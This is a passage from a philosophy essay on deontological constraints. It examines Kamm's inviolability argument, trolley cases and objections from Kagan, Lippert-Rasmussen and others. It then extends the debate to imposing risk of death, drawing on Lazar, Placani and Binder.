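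The paradox of deontology arises because A1 seems able to serve the value behind the constraint better by breaking it. Kamm answers that A1 cannot serve that value by breaking the constraint. In a 1989 paper she wrote that a morality which allowed such killings would be a "futilitarianism" of rights, since it would remove the right it was supposed to protect. Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, a doctoral thesis that reconstructs and extends Kamm's argument, points out that this is too quick, because a utilitarian of rights also believes in rights, but in weaker ones that give way when breaking one protects more. Kamm therefore needs premise 6, that the stronger rights make us more important. A morality without them might let more of us survive, she says, but we would be "less worth saving in our eyes."

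Richardson worries that the inviolability argument comes close to asserting its conclusion without support, as if people had a moral status that protected them from consequentialism. Richardson also finds it unclear why a consequentialist can't count inviolability, if it is a good, among the goods to promote.

The second worry has a fairly good answer. Everyone is just as inviolable if A1 kills P1 as if he doesn't, so a consequentialist who counts inviolability when comparing the two outcomes will find the same amount in both. But this answer creates a difficulty for Kamm, because if A1 impermissibly kills P1, two people live who would have died, and nobody becomes less inviolable. Bruns replies that every theory which sometimes forbids the best outcome has this feature. That's true, but it means that A1 has to refrain because P1's status makes the killing a wrong to P1, not in order to protect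 that status. Kamm's comparison of moralities does not by itself explain why that wrong should outweigh the wrongs to P2 and P3.

Nagel had earlier defended constraints from the agent's point of view. In "Personal Rights and Public Space" (1995), he cautiously endorsed the argument from status. He argues that we would all be worse off if there were no rights, because we would lack a status that is worth having whether or not anyone violates us. He admits that this is a curious way to argue that rights exist, but thinks it may be legitimate in ethics.

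Warren Quinn's related view concerns why rights against being harmed take precedence over rights to be helped. He argues that my body and mind are mine only if I have a say over what others do to them, and only if that say can prevail even when other people's needs are greater. If the surgeon could take his patient's organs whenever that would save more people, the patient would be more like a shared resource than a person with ends of his own. Quinn says more than Kamm about what the status protects. It is less clear that his view forbids committing one violation to prevent more, because A2 and A3 are about to override P2's and P3's say over their own bodies just as completely as A1 would override P1's.

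### Subordination

On Kamm's account, inviolability is qualified. She shares the common judgement that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side-track where it will kill one, but may not push a large man off a bridge to stop it. In both cases one person dies and five live. Bruns cites interview studies in which about 90 percent of people agreed with both judgements.

In Voorhoeve's rough version, Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm allows us to harm some people to save a greater number only if the harm is an effect or an aspect of the greater good itself. When the trolley turns away, the five are out of danger, and the same movement kills the one. In the bridge case, the harm has to come first, because the five are saved by the trolley hitting the man.

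She objects to the push because it subordinates the man to the five, by making harm to him the means of rescuing them. Turning the trolley does not subordinate the person on the side-track in this way. He is killed instead of the five, but the rescue would have gone just as well if the side-track had been empty.

Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced a harder case, in which the side-track loops back to the five from the other side. If the trolley didn't hit the person on the loop and stop, it would still kill the five. Bruns reads the Principle of Permissible Harm as forbidding the turn, because the rescue depends on the collision. But Kamm told Voorhoeve that turning the trolley may not treat the person as a mere means, because the bystander's immediate goal is to stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front, whereas the immediate goal on the bridge is to get the man onto the track.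 If she's right, whether one person is subordinated to others depends partly on the agent's reason for acting at each stage, not only on whether the rescue requires the victim.

We could raise our status, in Kamm's sense, by forbidding the side-track turn as well. When Voorhoeve asked her why we shouldn't do that, she replied that we don't construct morality and can't give ourselves a status, because what we are determines whether we have it. She compared moral principles to the grammar of a language, where nobody can change how adverbs work in five sentences and leave the rest alone.

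Lippert-Rasmussen makes a more damaging use of the same point. One morality might forbid turning trolleys but permit killing one person to prevent more killings, while another does the reverse. If inviolability depends only on how many kinds of harm others may not do to us, people could be equally inviolable under both. So a permission to kill in order to minimise killings need not lower our status overall, provided that we have enough protection elsewhere.

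Bruns has a decent reply to this example. He says we should compare moralities that differ only in whether they contain the constraint, and he doubts that Lippert-Rasmussen's first morality is coherent. Using a man as a trolley brake seems worse than killing him as a side effect, so it would be odd to permit the first and forbid the second. But he agrees that quantity alone can't explain the constraint, and he introduces hyperinviolability, a status that doesn't come in degrees. A being is hyperinviolable if others may not harm it in certain ways even to protect more of its kind from the same harm. On this definition, people are hyperinviolable if and only if constraints protect them.

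Lippert-Rasmussen would object that this begs the question. If the status that matters is by definition one that only constraints can give, someone who doubts constraints has no reason to think that we have it or that it is especially valuable. Bruns tries to give the status more content by reserving it for beings that can be wronged. It may be wrong to trample sunflowers for no reason, but nobody owes it to a sunflower not to. And it seems permissible to kill a few deer if overpopulation would otherwise kill many more. This separates people from deer and flowers, but it doesn't answer the doubter, who can agree that P1, P2 and P3 can all be wronged and still conclude that A1 should prevent two wrongs by committing one.

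Bruns mostly accepts this limit. He says he is trying to show that a morality with constraints is coherent, not that it is true. That is enough to answer the charge of paradox, but it doesn't explain why A1 should let P2 and P3 die.

### Being worth saving

Critics most often object that there are other ways to be important besides being protected from harm. Shelly Kagan grants that a constraint makes each of us more inviolable, but says that it also makes us less "saveable", since it limits what others may do to rescue us. He sees no reason to assume that inviolability is more important than saveability.

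Lippert-Rasmussen calls his version of this status unignorability. People are unignorable if, in some circumstances, others may not allow them to come to harm. He thinks that merely permitting A1 to kill P1 would not raise this status, since A1 could still ignore P2 and P3. But if A1 had a duty to kill P1, P2 and P3 would have a claim on him that they lack under a constraint, and so would everyone else who might be in their position.

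Michael Otsuka argues that my right not to be tortured would be worth little if I had no right to resist a torturer. If I can't resist, it seems that a bystander may do it for me. So it's a mark of our importance that others may enforce our rights. Otsuka asks why we wouldn't be even more important if they were also allowed to enforce them by harming an innocent person.

Kamm answers that saveability reveals a person's status only when we consider how much we should do to save her as an individual. If someone is drowning, we can ask how great a loss, short of death, we would impose on somebody else to save her. Asking how many people we would kill to save a thousand doesn't reveal any individual's status, because the answer depends on the size of the group. Someone might sacrifice a valuable jug to save a large enough collection of knick-knacks, and that wouldn't show that any one knick-knack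 had a high status.

This reply is plausible for P2. Nobody who would permit A1 to kill P1 to save two people thinks that he may kill P1 to save P2 alone, so the number of people makes the difference, not P2's own importance. But Kamm has to be careful with this reply, because the permission that is supposed to lower P1's inviolability also depends on there being two people to save. If group size doesn't show what P2 is worth, it may not show what P1 is worth either. When Voorhoeve suggested that a person is more inviolable if it takes twenty lives to override her right than if it takes two, Kamm said it wasn't straightforward that the number mattered. She mentioned Thomson's view that we should compare the right-holder's loss with the loss to each other person, one at a time. On that test, a morality that allows one killing to prevent two, but not one killing to prevent one, could leave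 P1 as inviolable as before.

Her best answer is probably that killing P1 is something A1 does to one particular individual, however many people's needs prompt him to do it. P2 could not claim, on his own, to be saved as one of two. This restores the asymmetry, but it relies on a difference between harming and saving that Kagan would want her to defend.

In another reply, Bruns compares two people. Jen lives in a world where nobody may kill her to prevent more killings. Joe lives in a world where people must sometimes kill one person to save a larger group that includes Joe. Suppose two strangers are tied to a trolley track, and the only way to save them is to blow up a nearby house where someone is asleep, so that the rubble blocks the track. You plant a bomb and have ten seconds to defuse it. You should defuse it if the sleeper is Jen but let it go off if the sleeper is Joe, since a morality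 that required you both to kill him and to rescue him from being killed would defeat itself. So Joe is more saveable than Jen when he is in the larger group but less saveable when his death would save others, and he is clearly less inviolable.

The obvious response is that Joe could be either of the two strangers, so he gains in two positions and loses in only one. Bruns says that status doesn't add up like this, since somebody else's being saveable doesn't make Joe more saveable. That seems right, but Bruns counts one of Joe's losses twice. The only reason you may not defuse the bomb under Joe is that you are required to kill him, and Bruns has already counted that requirement as a loss of inviolability. Counting it again as a loss of saveability makes Joe look worse off than he is. Without the double counting, Kagan's question is still open.

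### Good if true

Kamm has written that a world populated by more important beings is better, and many readers take her to be arguing that we are inviolable because it would be better if we were. This looks like wishful thinking, as if a hiker miles from shelter concluded that it wasn't raining because she would be better off if it weren't.

Nagel noticed the problem, but he thought such an inference might be acceptable where the conclusion is moral, because making the world better may count in favour of a morality. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling object to grounding constraints in the value of a status at all, and Bruns discusses two questions from their 1998 paper. They ask how there can be two moral worlds to compare, since if we are bound to live in the better one, the other was never possible. They also ask in what sense the world with constraints is better, since it may contain more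 killings. A utilitarian of rights has a good reason to prefer the world in which A1 may act.

Bruns answers the former question by moving from worlds to theories. The weather settles whether it rains, but he thinks that two opposed moral theories can both remain live possibilities, and that we should then accept whichever one represents the preferable world. He concedes that he has no independent argument that the world with constraints is preferable. He therefore concludes only that if we care more about the standing of persons than about what happens to them, we have reason to accept a theory with constraints.

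Quinn's order of explanation is better. He says that it is good to respect people's rights because they have them, and that they have them because it's fitting that they should, not because it would be good for others to respect them. Kamm's remarks to Voorhoeve suggest that she agrees at least that status doesn't follow from its benefits. When he asked her what it is about us that requires this treatment, she said she didn't know, but suspected it has something to do with our being rational. She added that she must have some conception of the person from which the rest follows, since she has the intuitions that express it, but she couldn't yet articulate it.

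If the intuitions are our only guide to that conception, the argument avoids the hiker's mistake but loses much of its force against anyone who lacks them. Its premise is then the judgement that A1 may not kill P1, and its conclusion is what people must be like if that judgement is true. Someone who finds the judgement irrational can reject the inference, much as Richardson feared.

One can also doubt that the status would be worth having. Bruns imagines three people voting on whether to permit minimising violations before they are randomly assigned the places of P1, P2 and P3. If everyone follows the rule that A1 is under, each voter has a one in three chance of dying if they permit the killing of P1 and a two in three chance if they forbid it. It seems sensible to vote for permission and give up the higher status. Binder (2015), in *The Coptown Case*, goes further and denies that inviolability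 gives people any more dignity than they have when a utilitarian counts their welfare along with everyone else's.

Kamm doesn't have to claim that status is worth more to a person than her life. We wouldn't ordinarily decide what a surgeon may do to a patient by asking which rule would have given her the best odds of survival before she knew whether she was healthy. But the lottery makes it harder to say that the constraint is good for the people it fails to save, since P2 may reasonably prefer to be alive with a slightly lower status.

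### Does it matter who does the killing?

If a victim's status explains the constraint, the constraint may not need to be agent-relative, though most philosophers assume it is. The usual argument for agent-relativity is that A1's killing of P1 differs from the killings of P2 and P3 only in being one killing instead of two and in being done by A1. The smaller number counts in favour of killing P1, so if killing P1 is still wrong, it must be because A1 would be the killer.

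Bruns thinks this mistakes what a defender of constraints has to explain. Since all three killings are wrong for the same reason, the defender has to explain why the larger number of wrongs on one side doesn't make killing P1 permissible, not find something especially bad about A1's act. Hyperinviolability explains this without mentioning A1. Kamm has compared the constraint to being unable to walk through a solid wall. I can't walk through mine, but there need not be anything special about me or my wall, since other people can't walk through theirs either.

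Bruns also uses hyperinviolability to address a problem for Tom Dougherty's agent-neutral formula, which tells everyone to ensure that no one kills to prevent more killings. Suppose the Joker is about to kill five people. Robin can stop him only by killing two others, and Bruce can stop Robin only by killing one. If Bruce aimed to minimise preventive killings, he should kill the one. Bruns words the constraint to cover the whole chain. Each person should ensure that nobody kills, even to ensure that nobody kills to prevent further killings, and so on for as many agents as there are. Bruce may not kill the one, because that person is hyperinviolable, so he has no permissible way to stop Robin.

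The rule that Bruce follows is still agent-relative in form, because it tells him not to kill rather than to minimise killing. Bruns denies that its justification is agent-relative. He says each agent must in practice attend to her own killings, but not because they matter more. If he is right, a victim-focused rationale can support an agent-relative rule, and bystanders should side with the victim as well. Suppose Barbara, standing on the bridge, could easily stop Bruce from pushing the large man in front of the trolley. On Bruns's view, the constraint gives her a reason to stop him, although the five will then die.

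Bruns is unsure about a variation in which Bruce has already pushed the man into the path of a boulder, and Barbara can pull him clear. Saving him would put five people back in danger. Bruns says that a defender of constraints could take either view on whether she should, because the constraint gives Barbara only a reason to intervene, which other reasons may outweigh. But the same five lives don't outweigh Bruce's reason not to push. If the man's status is all that matters, it is hard to see why it should constrain Bruce more than Barbara, unless it makes a difference that Bruce would be the one to kill him.

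## Whether exposure to risk violates a person's status

Kamm's argument concerns what others may do to a person, not whether anyone dies. It may therefore seem to apply to risk, since most people put at risk are not harmed. But inviolability under risk can mean two things, and they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the risk violated a survivor's status.

On the permission reading, a person's inviolability consists entirely in what others may do to her. On the life-and-body reading, it protects only her life and body, so only killing or injuring her violates it. The readings agree about A1 and P1, because A1 would do something nobody may do and would also take a life. They disagree about the roulette case, where A does something nobody may do but the sleeper wakes up unhurt.

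### If status lies in permissions

We can apply Kamm's argument about killing to exposure to risk. Suppose Owen may expose Dana to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to stop five other people from being exposed to such a risk. Dana has her status simply as a person, so others may do the same to anyone in her place, including the five people Owen would protect. All six are then less inviolable than they would be if morality prohibited this, whether or not Owen exposes Dana and whether or not she dies.

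The permission reading thus treats the exposed and the killed alike. But on Kamm's account only a permission lowers a person's status, so neither loses any if the act was wrong. If Owen has no permission to expose Dana and does it anyway, her status is as high as before, and the same is true of the sleeper and P1. All three have a complaint because someone treated them in a way their status rules out.

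This assumes that a person's status rules out exposing her to risk in the first place. Woollard (2008), in *Intricate Ethics and Inviolability*, thinks Kamm shows only that if some feature of a person protects her from a kind of treatment, nobody may treat her that way, even to reduce how often people are treated that way. The logic of inviolability doesn't show that people have this protection, even against being killed.

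Kamm's more modest result carries over to risk. If Dana has a status that protects her from exposure to risk, Owen may not expose her to prevent five other people from being exposed. A constraint on imposing risk, like the constraint on killing, then may not be violated even to minimise violations of it. But the argument can't show that Dana has this status. Woollard adds to Kagan's point about saveability that a principle requiring us to save people, even by killing a smaller number, also protects either everyone or no one. Someone could likewise propose that each of us has a status that entitles us to be rescued from risk, even when the rescuer has to endanger someone else. The five would have that status, and Owen would disregard it if he left Dana alone.

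### If status protects life and body

A defender of the life-and-body reading can draw on Stephen Perry's account of harm. As Placani (2017) describes it in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, Perry distinguishes core interests, such as life, health, dignity and bodily integrity, from interests that derive from them. My interest in your not putting me at risk of injury, for example, derives from my interest in your not injuring me. Perry thinks that you harm me only if you set back the core interest. The defender can likewise say that you violate my status only if you set back the core interest.

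On this reading, Owen will probably violate nobody, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will violate Dana as completely as A1 would violate P1. The reading also easily explains the toast case, since someone whose toaster starts no fire violates no one. But it implies that A did not violate the sleeper either. We could still call A reckless or wicked, but we would have to deny that the sleeper in particular can complain of being violated, which is hard to believe.

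Suppose morality allowed people to play Russian roulette on sleeping people. About one game in six would end in a death. If the player in a fatal game had permission to pull the trigger, morality permits some killings for fun, and nobody's life is inviolable. If he did not, his permission depended on which chamber came up, which he couldn't have known when he pulled the trigger.

The defender can avoid this problem by specifying the sense of "permissible". Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, distinguishes what is wrong given all the facts, what is wrong given the agent's evidence, and what is wrong given the agent's beliefs. If status concerns only the first, killing the sleeper always violates it and pulling the trigger on an empty chamber never does. This is consistent, but it gives A no guidance, because he doesn't know whether the chamber is empty. The life-and-body reading therefore needs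 a separate principle for acts that might violate someone, and inviolability doesn't supply one.

### Better odds of survival

The permission reading also faces a difficulty, because people would often be safer if others were allowed to violate them. Bruns's three voters are one example. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, describes a larger one called Epidemic, in which everyone in the world will catch a disease and fall unconscious. One person in six will produce antibodies and recover, but nobody can predict who. A policy of extracting the antibodies would kill each producer and save five others, raising each person's chance of surviving from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6.

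The same is true of Dana and the five people whom the strangers threaten. Suppose the six of them drew lots for Dana's place. If Owen may act, each has a 1 in 6 chance of drawing that place and facing a 1 in 1,000 risk, for an overall risk of 1 in 6,000. If he may not act, each faces an overall risk of 5 in 6,000. The permission would therefore cut each person's risk to a fifth.

Kamm can accept all of this. She told Voorhoeve that people's worth depends on how their nature requires us to treat them, while their odds of survival concern only what may happen to them. So on her view, a permission can improve everyone's odds of survival and still lower everyone's status.

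But then exposure can't lower a person's status merely by worsening her odds, since it would be inconsistent to ignore the odds when a permission improves them and appeal to them when an act worsens them. Many things worsen people's odds without bearing on their status, such as loose rocks above a path or a city's closing an ambulance station. If exposing Dana is an affront to her status, the reason has to do with how or why Owen raised her chance of dying, not with the fact that it rose by a tenth of a percentage point.

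*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog post, discusses a case of Kowalczyk's that separates a person's risk of death from the way they would be killed. Three people are trapped in separate suitcases. Two suitcases lie in the path of a trolley, and the third is on a footbridge above and could be pushed off to stop the trolley. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase. Pushing lowers each person's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and the post adds that all their families would want you to push. Deontologists disagree about the case. Those who hold what the post calls ex ante deontology think you may breach a constraint if doing so is in everyone's expected interest, so they think you should push.

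Kamm's premises seem to count against pushing. Whoever is on the bridge has her status as a person, and she keeps it even if nobody can name her. The problem is that the theory then protects the status of three people by forbidding the one act that each of them would choose. It would be easier to say that the constraint gives way when everyone stands to gain. That concession wouldn't help Owen as things stand, because he knows he would be exposing Dana, and her risk would rise from nothing to 1 in 1,000. It would help him if the six people actually drew lots, or if he didn't know which of them he would expose.

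### Driving and doorbells

Permission to drive is also a problem on the permission reading. People are permitted to drive past Dana's house every day, and each driver imposes a small risk of death on her. If permission to endanger her makes her less inviolable, she is already somewhat violable, and so is everyone else.

One response is that inviolability comes in degrees. Kamm seems to accept this, since her article *Failures of Just War Theory* partly compares how inviolable various types of people are. Perhaps a permission to drive lowers our status a little and a permission to play roulette lowers it a lot. But the size of the risk can't distinguish them, since roulette could be safer than driving if the revolver came from a large enough set in which most were unloaded.

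So inviolability must also distinguish between kinds of risky act, and Kamm's idea of subordination helps to draw the distinction. A driver doesn't use the people he endangers, since he would arrive just as well if the streets were empty. But Owen needs Dana's exposure because it stops the strangers. A status that protects people from being used would allow the driving and rule out what Owen does.

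As it stands, though, Kamm's principle doesn't quite apply to Owen. Richardson explains that it covers both evils to a person and involving her without her consent when this will foreseeably lead to an evil to her. Owen involves Dana without her consent, but he foresees that she will almost certainly be fine. The principle would cover her if it applied to involvement that *might* lead to an evil, but then it would cover far too much. If a gang is beating a man in the street at night, surely you may ring a stranger's doorbell so that his lights will frighten them away, even though you are involving him without his consent as a means of saving someone else, and there is a minute chance that he will fall on the stairs and die.

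Using someone in a way that carries a minute risk to her life is often fine, although using her by killing her is not. The size of the risk therefore matters when an act uses people. This is awkward for the permission reading, which was supposed to treat people exposed to a risk of death the same as people who are killed. We need an account of what imposing a risk on someone implies about her, and how this varies with the probability of death.

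### Lazar's demolition worker

Lazar offers such an account, using the example of Allie, a demolition worker about to blow up a building. In one case, her colleagues have checked it, she hears nothing, and the probability that someone is inside is 0.01. In another, she hears a voice that might be from a television, and the probability is 0.8. In both cases she goes ahead and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside through no fault of his own.

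Many philosophers would say that Allie is more to blame in the second case, or that she acts wrongly in light of her evidence only in that case, but that in light of all the facts her two acts are equally wrong. Lazar disagrees and defends a principle he calls Risky Killing: other things equal, an act that kills an innocent person is objectively worse the more likely it was, when the agent acted, to kill an innocent person. "Worse" here means a graver wrong to the victim, although other reasons may still justify the act.

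His first argument is about respect. Let B be the value Allie sets on the commercial benefit of the demolition, and V the value she sets on not killing an innocent person. She is sure to get the benefit and has a probability p of killing someone, so by going ahead she shows that

B ≥ pV, or equivalently V ≤ B/p.

If the probability that Bruce is inside is 0.01, we can infer only that she values not killing an innocent person at no more than 100 times the profits. At 0.8, the limit is 1.25 times the profits, which Lazar calls an egregious underestimate of Bruce's interests and standing. If she knew he was inside, the limit would be the profits themselves. Lazar concludes that her act expresses disrespect in rough proportion to the probability. She needn't feel ill will, because indifference is enough, and being sorry about Bruce doesn't remove the disrespect if she presses the plunger anyway.

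On Lazar's account, the relevant probability is Allie's own degree of confidence, provided it is sincere and sane. Suppose she hears a scream and believes that it comes from a bushbaby, a small primate whose cry sounds human. This belief is very stupid, since she is in central London and nowhere near the zoo. But Lazar thinks that her act reveals only the attitude that fits her mistaken belief, because we can't learn anything about someone's attitudes from probabilities she is unaware of. The account has an uncomfortable implication for victims, which is that Owen would show Dana no disrespect if he foolishly but sincerely thought there was no risk to her, however strong the evidence of danger. Lazar mentions but doesn't develop an alternative on which acts convey attitudes as words carry meanings, whatever the agent thinks.

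He denies that all this is only about blame. If someone drugged Allie against her will and so made her reckless, she might be blameless, but her act would express just as much disrespect. Conversely, if she takes a 0.8 risk, but the building is empty and there is no relevant scenario in which anyone would have been inside, she is to blame but has wronged nobody.

### Security

Lazar's other argument draws on Philip Pettit's idea that some goods depend on what would happen in other circumstances as well as on what actually happens. Two people are not really friends if one of them would drop the other for losing his money. Lazar thinks security is a good of this kind. To be secure, I must avoid wrongful harm both in fact and in the relevant scenarios in which I am less lucky. He values security partly because people who depend on luck have less control over their lives, and partly because it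 is good to be an object of other people's concern.

When Allie proceeds at a risk of 0.8, she shows that she would also proceed at any lower risk, whereas proceeding at 0.01 shows only that she would proceed at 0.01 or less. In the riskier case she is ready to kill in more scenarios, so she makes Bruce's survival depend more on luck. Lazar adds that Bruce would have had this complaint if he had lived, and that he doesn't lose it because he was unlucky and died.

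The security argument can't support a constraint, though it seems promising for Dana, whose complaint would not depend on whether she dies. Lazar says that a person is secure partly because others are disposed to protect her against threats. If Owen is disposed to stop people from endangering strangers, he makes the five more secure. He also makes one person less secure. Security, like saveability, therefore gives the people on both sides a claim, and if security is what matters, Owen should go ahead.

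### What Owen's choice reveals

Disrespect looks like a better basis for a constraint, because Owen would be disrespecting Dana, whereas the strangers are disrespecting the five. But applying Lazar's formula to Owen gives an unexpected result.

Let V be the value Owen sets on not killing an innocent person himself, and W the value he sets on preventing a killing by someone else. If he goes ahead, he accepts a 0.001 chance of killing Dana in order to remove five such chances created by the strangers. His choice shows that

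5 × 0.001W ≥ 0.001V, or V ≤ 5W.

Now suppose every risk were a certainty, so that Owen would be killing Dana to stop five killings. His choice would still show that 5W ≥ V, because the probabilities appear on both sides and cancel out. Allie's choice becomes less damning as the risk she imposes falls, because her profits stay the same. But Owen's choice shows the same thing when the risk he imposes on Dana falls along with the risks he prevents.

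This doesn't refute Lazar's principle, which compares acts that are otherwise equal. But it undermines the natural thought that Owen shows Dana only a thousandth of the disrespect he would show by killing her. If killing one person to stop five killings is disrespectful because of how the killer ranks his own killings against other people's, Owen ranks them the same way when the risk of death he imposes is 1 in 1,000.

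It also shows that the formula alone can't explain what is wrong with either act. Someone who thinks all killings are equally bad sets V equal to W, and he undervalues nobody's life by killing one person to stop five killings. To call this disrespectful, we have to say that he respects Dana's interests but not her standing, which is what Kamm was trying to explain. Lazar thinks disrespect can remain even when an act is justified. If Allie has to demolish the building at once to stop it from collapsing onto a school, she still disrespects Bruce, and this increases the good needed to justify killing him. That may well be true of Owen and Dana, but it doesn't tell us whether sparing five people an equal risk is enough.

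Lazar's main subject is risks that end in death, and he sets aside the debate about whether people have rights against pure risks. But his arguments assume that we have reasons not to impose risks even when nobody gets hurt. For instance, he takes it as clear that if Allie plays Russian roulette on Bruce and Bruce survives, she wrongs him more gravely with three bullets in the gun than with one.

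Lazar's view is harder to apply when there are many possible victims. Suppose Bruce is one of ten people who might be in the building, and there is a 0.8 chance one of them is inside. His own risk is only 0.08, but Lazar thinks Allie wrongs him as much as if he were the only person who might be inside, because she disrespects an equal member of the moral community who turns out to be Bruce. Lazar suggests that Bruce complains on behalf of everyone who could have been in his position. If no one is inside, nobody turns out to be the victim, and we have to decide whether Allie disrespected all ten people a little or none of them.

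### Aiming at someone

Placani argues that some pure risks are both wrongs and harms, because people have an interest in dignity that others can set back without injuring them. In one example, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, and a passing car blocks the shot. The mother is unhurt, but Placani thinks she is worse off, because her daughter has made her a target and so denied her equal moral standing. The account also applies to a person in a coma whom somebody shoots at and misses.

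This fits Kamm's view better than it may seem to, because Kamm and Placani are talking about different things. For Kamm, status is the treatment a person is entitled to, and impermissible acts leave a person's inviolability as it was. Placani, who warns against treating dignity as something a person can't lose, is concerned with the regard a person actually receives from others. The daughter can deny her mother's standing without reducing it, just as a thief can ignore my ownership of a bicycle without ending it.

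Placani distinguishes increasing the chance of harm in order to bring the harm about from increasing it for some other reason, and she limits her main argument to the first. Martin, who organises a drag race, is an example of the second. He puts obstacles on the course to make the race more exciting. He intends the extra danger, but he would be devastated if anyone got hurt. Placani says that reckless and negligent acts can also damage dignity, but she doesn't try to determine which ones do.

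Owen is more like Martin. He needs Dana to be in danger but not to be hurt, and he will be relieved if she is unharmed. The roulette player may be like Martin too, if he enjoys the suspense and would be horrified by a shot. Since playing roulette on a sleeper is a very clear case of disrespect, Placani's account should extend to at least some people who intend the risk but not the harm. The best way to extend it is probably to say that A treats the sleeper's life as something he may stake for his own purposes. Owen also stakes Dana's life without asking her. His purposes are much better, and that might justify what he does, but he has still made a decision about her life that was not his to make.

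### Punishing people who may be innocent

Binder considers a series of problems about deserved punishment when the facts are in doubt. He concludes that under uncertainty, deontologists can't avoid the trade-offs that inviolable status was meant to rule out.

Suppose a criminal court convicts a thousand defendants, each of whom is 99 percent likely to be guilty. We should expect about ten of them to be innocent. If innocent people have an inviolable status that rules out any risk of punishing them, the court can never convict anyone. If the court may convict at 99 percent, someone had to decide that this was high enough. At 99.9 percent, we would expect only one of a thousand convicts to be innocent, but the court would have to acquit many more guilty people, some of whom would go on to hurt others. Choosing the standard of proof therefore means weighing the interests of innocent people who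 will go to prison against the interests of others.

Kamm has a partial answer. A judge who convicts an innocent man in good faith punishes him because she believes he deserves it. She doesn't use him to protect others, as an official would by framing a man to calm a mob. Framing a person can violate his status at any level of risk, even if the standard of proof is settled in some other way. But Binder's objection holds against a status that is supposed to rule out all trade-offs. Once a court may convict on the evidence, each of us may go to prison for something we didn't do, and a defender of the permission reading has to count this as a loss of status or explain why it isn't one.

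### Is it the same wrong?

The wrong done to a person who is exposed to a risk of death and survives differs in kind, not just in degree, from the wrong of being killed. A person who is killed has usually suffered both.

In an example of Lazar's, Allie exposes Bruce and Charlie to the same risk at the same time. Bruce dies, but Charlie miraculously survives. Lazar says that Allie has damaged the security of both men but has violated only Bruce's right to life. Similarly, Charlie has every complaint that Bruce has about Allie's disrespect, and lacks only the complaint about being killed.

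Exposing a person to a risk of death differs in kind from killing her, because the gravity of the exposure and the loss she suffers can vary independently. A man who survives a game of Russian roulette with five bullets in six chambers has suffered a very grave wrong but lost nothing. If Allie kills Bruce by an act that had a 0.01 probability of killing him, he has lost everything, though the act showed him little disrespect. An exposure doesn't become a killing as the probability of death approaches one. If a person survives a 99.9 percent risk, nobody has violated her right to life.

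Placani would describe the relationship differently. Like Finkelstein, she thinks that an injury includes the harm of the risk, as a plant includes the seed it grew from. That seems right about how badly off victims are. But Bruce can object both to his death and to Allie's indifference, and the first objection doesn't include the second.

Neither reading of inviolability fits this answer exactly. The life-and-body reading leaves out Charlie's complaint. The permission reading includes it, but only by describing what happened to Charlie and Bruce as treatment that their status rules out, a description so general that it would also fit a theft.

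The doorbell case suggests that the exposed person's complaint can be overridden. A plausible test, which adapts Thomson's idea of comparing losses one person at a time, is that you may use someone by exposing her to a risk only if one of the people you are helping faces a much greater risk. On this test, you may ring the bell because the man in the street is in far more danger than the man in bed, but Owen may not expose Dana because none of the five faces a greater risk than she would. It doesn't matter whether the danger to the five comes from strangers or from falling rocks.

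This gives Dana a constraint that applies to pure risk and forbids Owen to put her at risk even to prevent more impositions of the same kind, but it is very strict. Suppose there are a thousand strangers instead of five, each about to impose an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of death on a different person. If Owen does nothing, the chance that at least one person dies is about 63 percent. If he acts, Dana has a 99.9 percent chance of being unharmed. The test still forbids him to act, which seems wrong. A threshold might allow him to, as many deontologists already let a constraint on killing give way when a thousand lives are at stake. But it seems plausible that Owen may act for the sake of twenty people, and much less plausible that A1 may kill P1 to save twenty. If that difference is sound, a person's status protects her more strongly against being killed than against being put at risk, even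 when the ratio of risks on the two sides is the same as the ratio of deaths.

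## The agent's relation to harm he may cause

Many people think that A1 has a stronger reason not to kill P1 than a bystander has to stop A1, because A1 would be the killer. The agent-focused rationale starts from this thought.

### Being guided by evil

Thomas Nagel's version, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), concerns intention. Steuwer retells Nagel's example. You are driving an injured stranger to hospital at night. She will live, but she is in great pain. Your car breaks down, and the elderly woman at the nearest house sees the blood on your hands and locks herself in a room with her car keys. Her grandchild is still outside the room, and if you twisted the child's arm, the screams would bring her out. The stranger's pain is far worse than the child's would be, but it seems you may not twist the child's arm.

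Now suppose you are driving the stranger past the house and see the woman about to twist the child's arm herself. You could stop to protect the child, but the stranger would have to wait. Here it seems that you may drive on. The child suffers just as much, so the difference seems to lie in what you do.

On Nagel's account, when you intend a result, you let it guide your actions. If you are twisting a child's arm to make him scream and he doesn't, you have to twist harder. You would be pursuing the child's pain as people normally pursue good things, whereas "the essence of evil is that it should repel us."

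This needs a correction, because a driver who hates children might leave the child to the old woman for that reason. Steuwer borrows the correction from defenders of the doctrine of double effect, the view that we may sometimes cause as a side effect a harm that we may not aim at. He asks whether the act has a justification that doesn't depend on the harm. The stranger's need for a hospital justifies driving on, even if this driver doesn't care about it. There is no such justification for twisting the child's arm, because the plan works only if the child is hurt.

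### Whose complaint, and against whom

Steuwer's own view starts from the idea that each of us is primarily responsible for his own actions. Otherwise, he argues, we would regard our acts purely as means to good outcomes, and remorse would make no sense. A remorseful person thinks not only that something bad happened, but that she did it and that this is a stain on her life. Other people have the same responsibility for their lives, so anyone who harms them takes over a decision that belongs to them. Steuwer quotes Ronald Dworkin's comparison of people to swimmers in separate lanes. We must sometimes cross into another lane to help, but the duty not to cross to interfere is much stricter.

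He then asks what each person could say to A1. P1 can complain that A1 would be killing him. P2 and P3 can also complain about being killed, but only to A2 and A3. They can complain to A1 at most that he failed to save them, which is a weaker complaint. This explains why A1 may not kill P1, and it does so without claiming that P1's death would be worse than theirs or that P1 is inviolable.

The same account applies when the danger has a natural source. Steuwer imagines two trolleys, each heading for a different group of workmen. A villain set one in motion, the other broke loose by itself, and you can divert only one. He thinks you may save either group. If that's right, it doesn't matter to Owen's choice whether the five people he could protect are in danger from reckless strangers or falling rocks. In both cases, they ask him for help, and Dana asks him not to endanger her.

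### Kamm's objection

Kamm thinks that rationales of this kind base the constraint on killing on something about the agent, when the reason for it lies in the victim. She relies partly on her case of the repentant bomber, who can stop her own bomb from killing five people only by killing a sixth. All six, it seems, can make the same complaint against the bomber.

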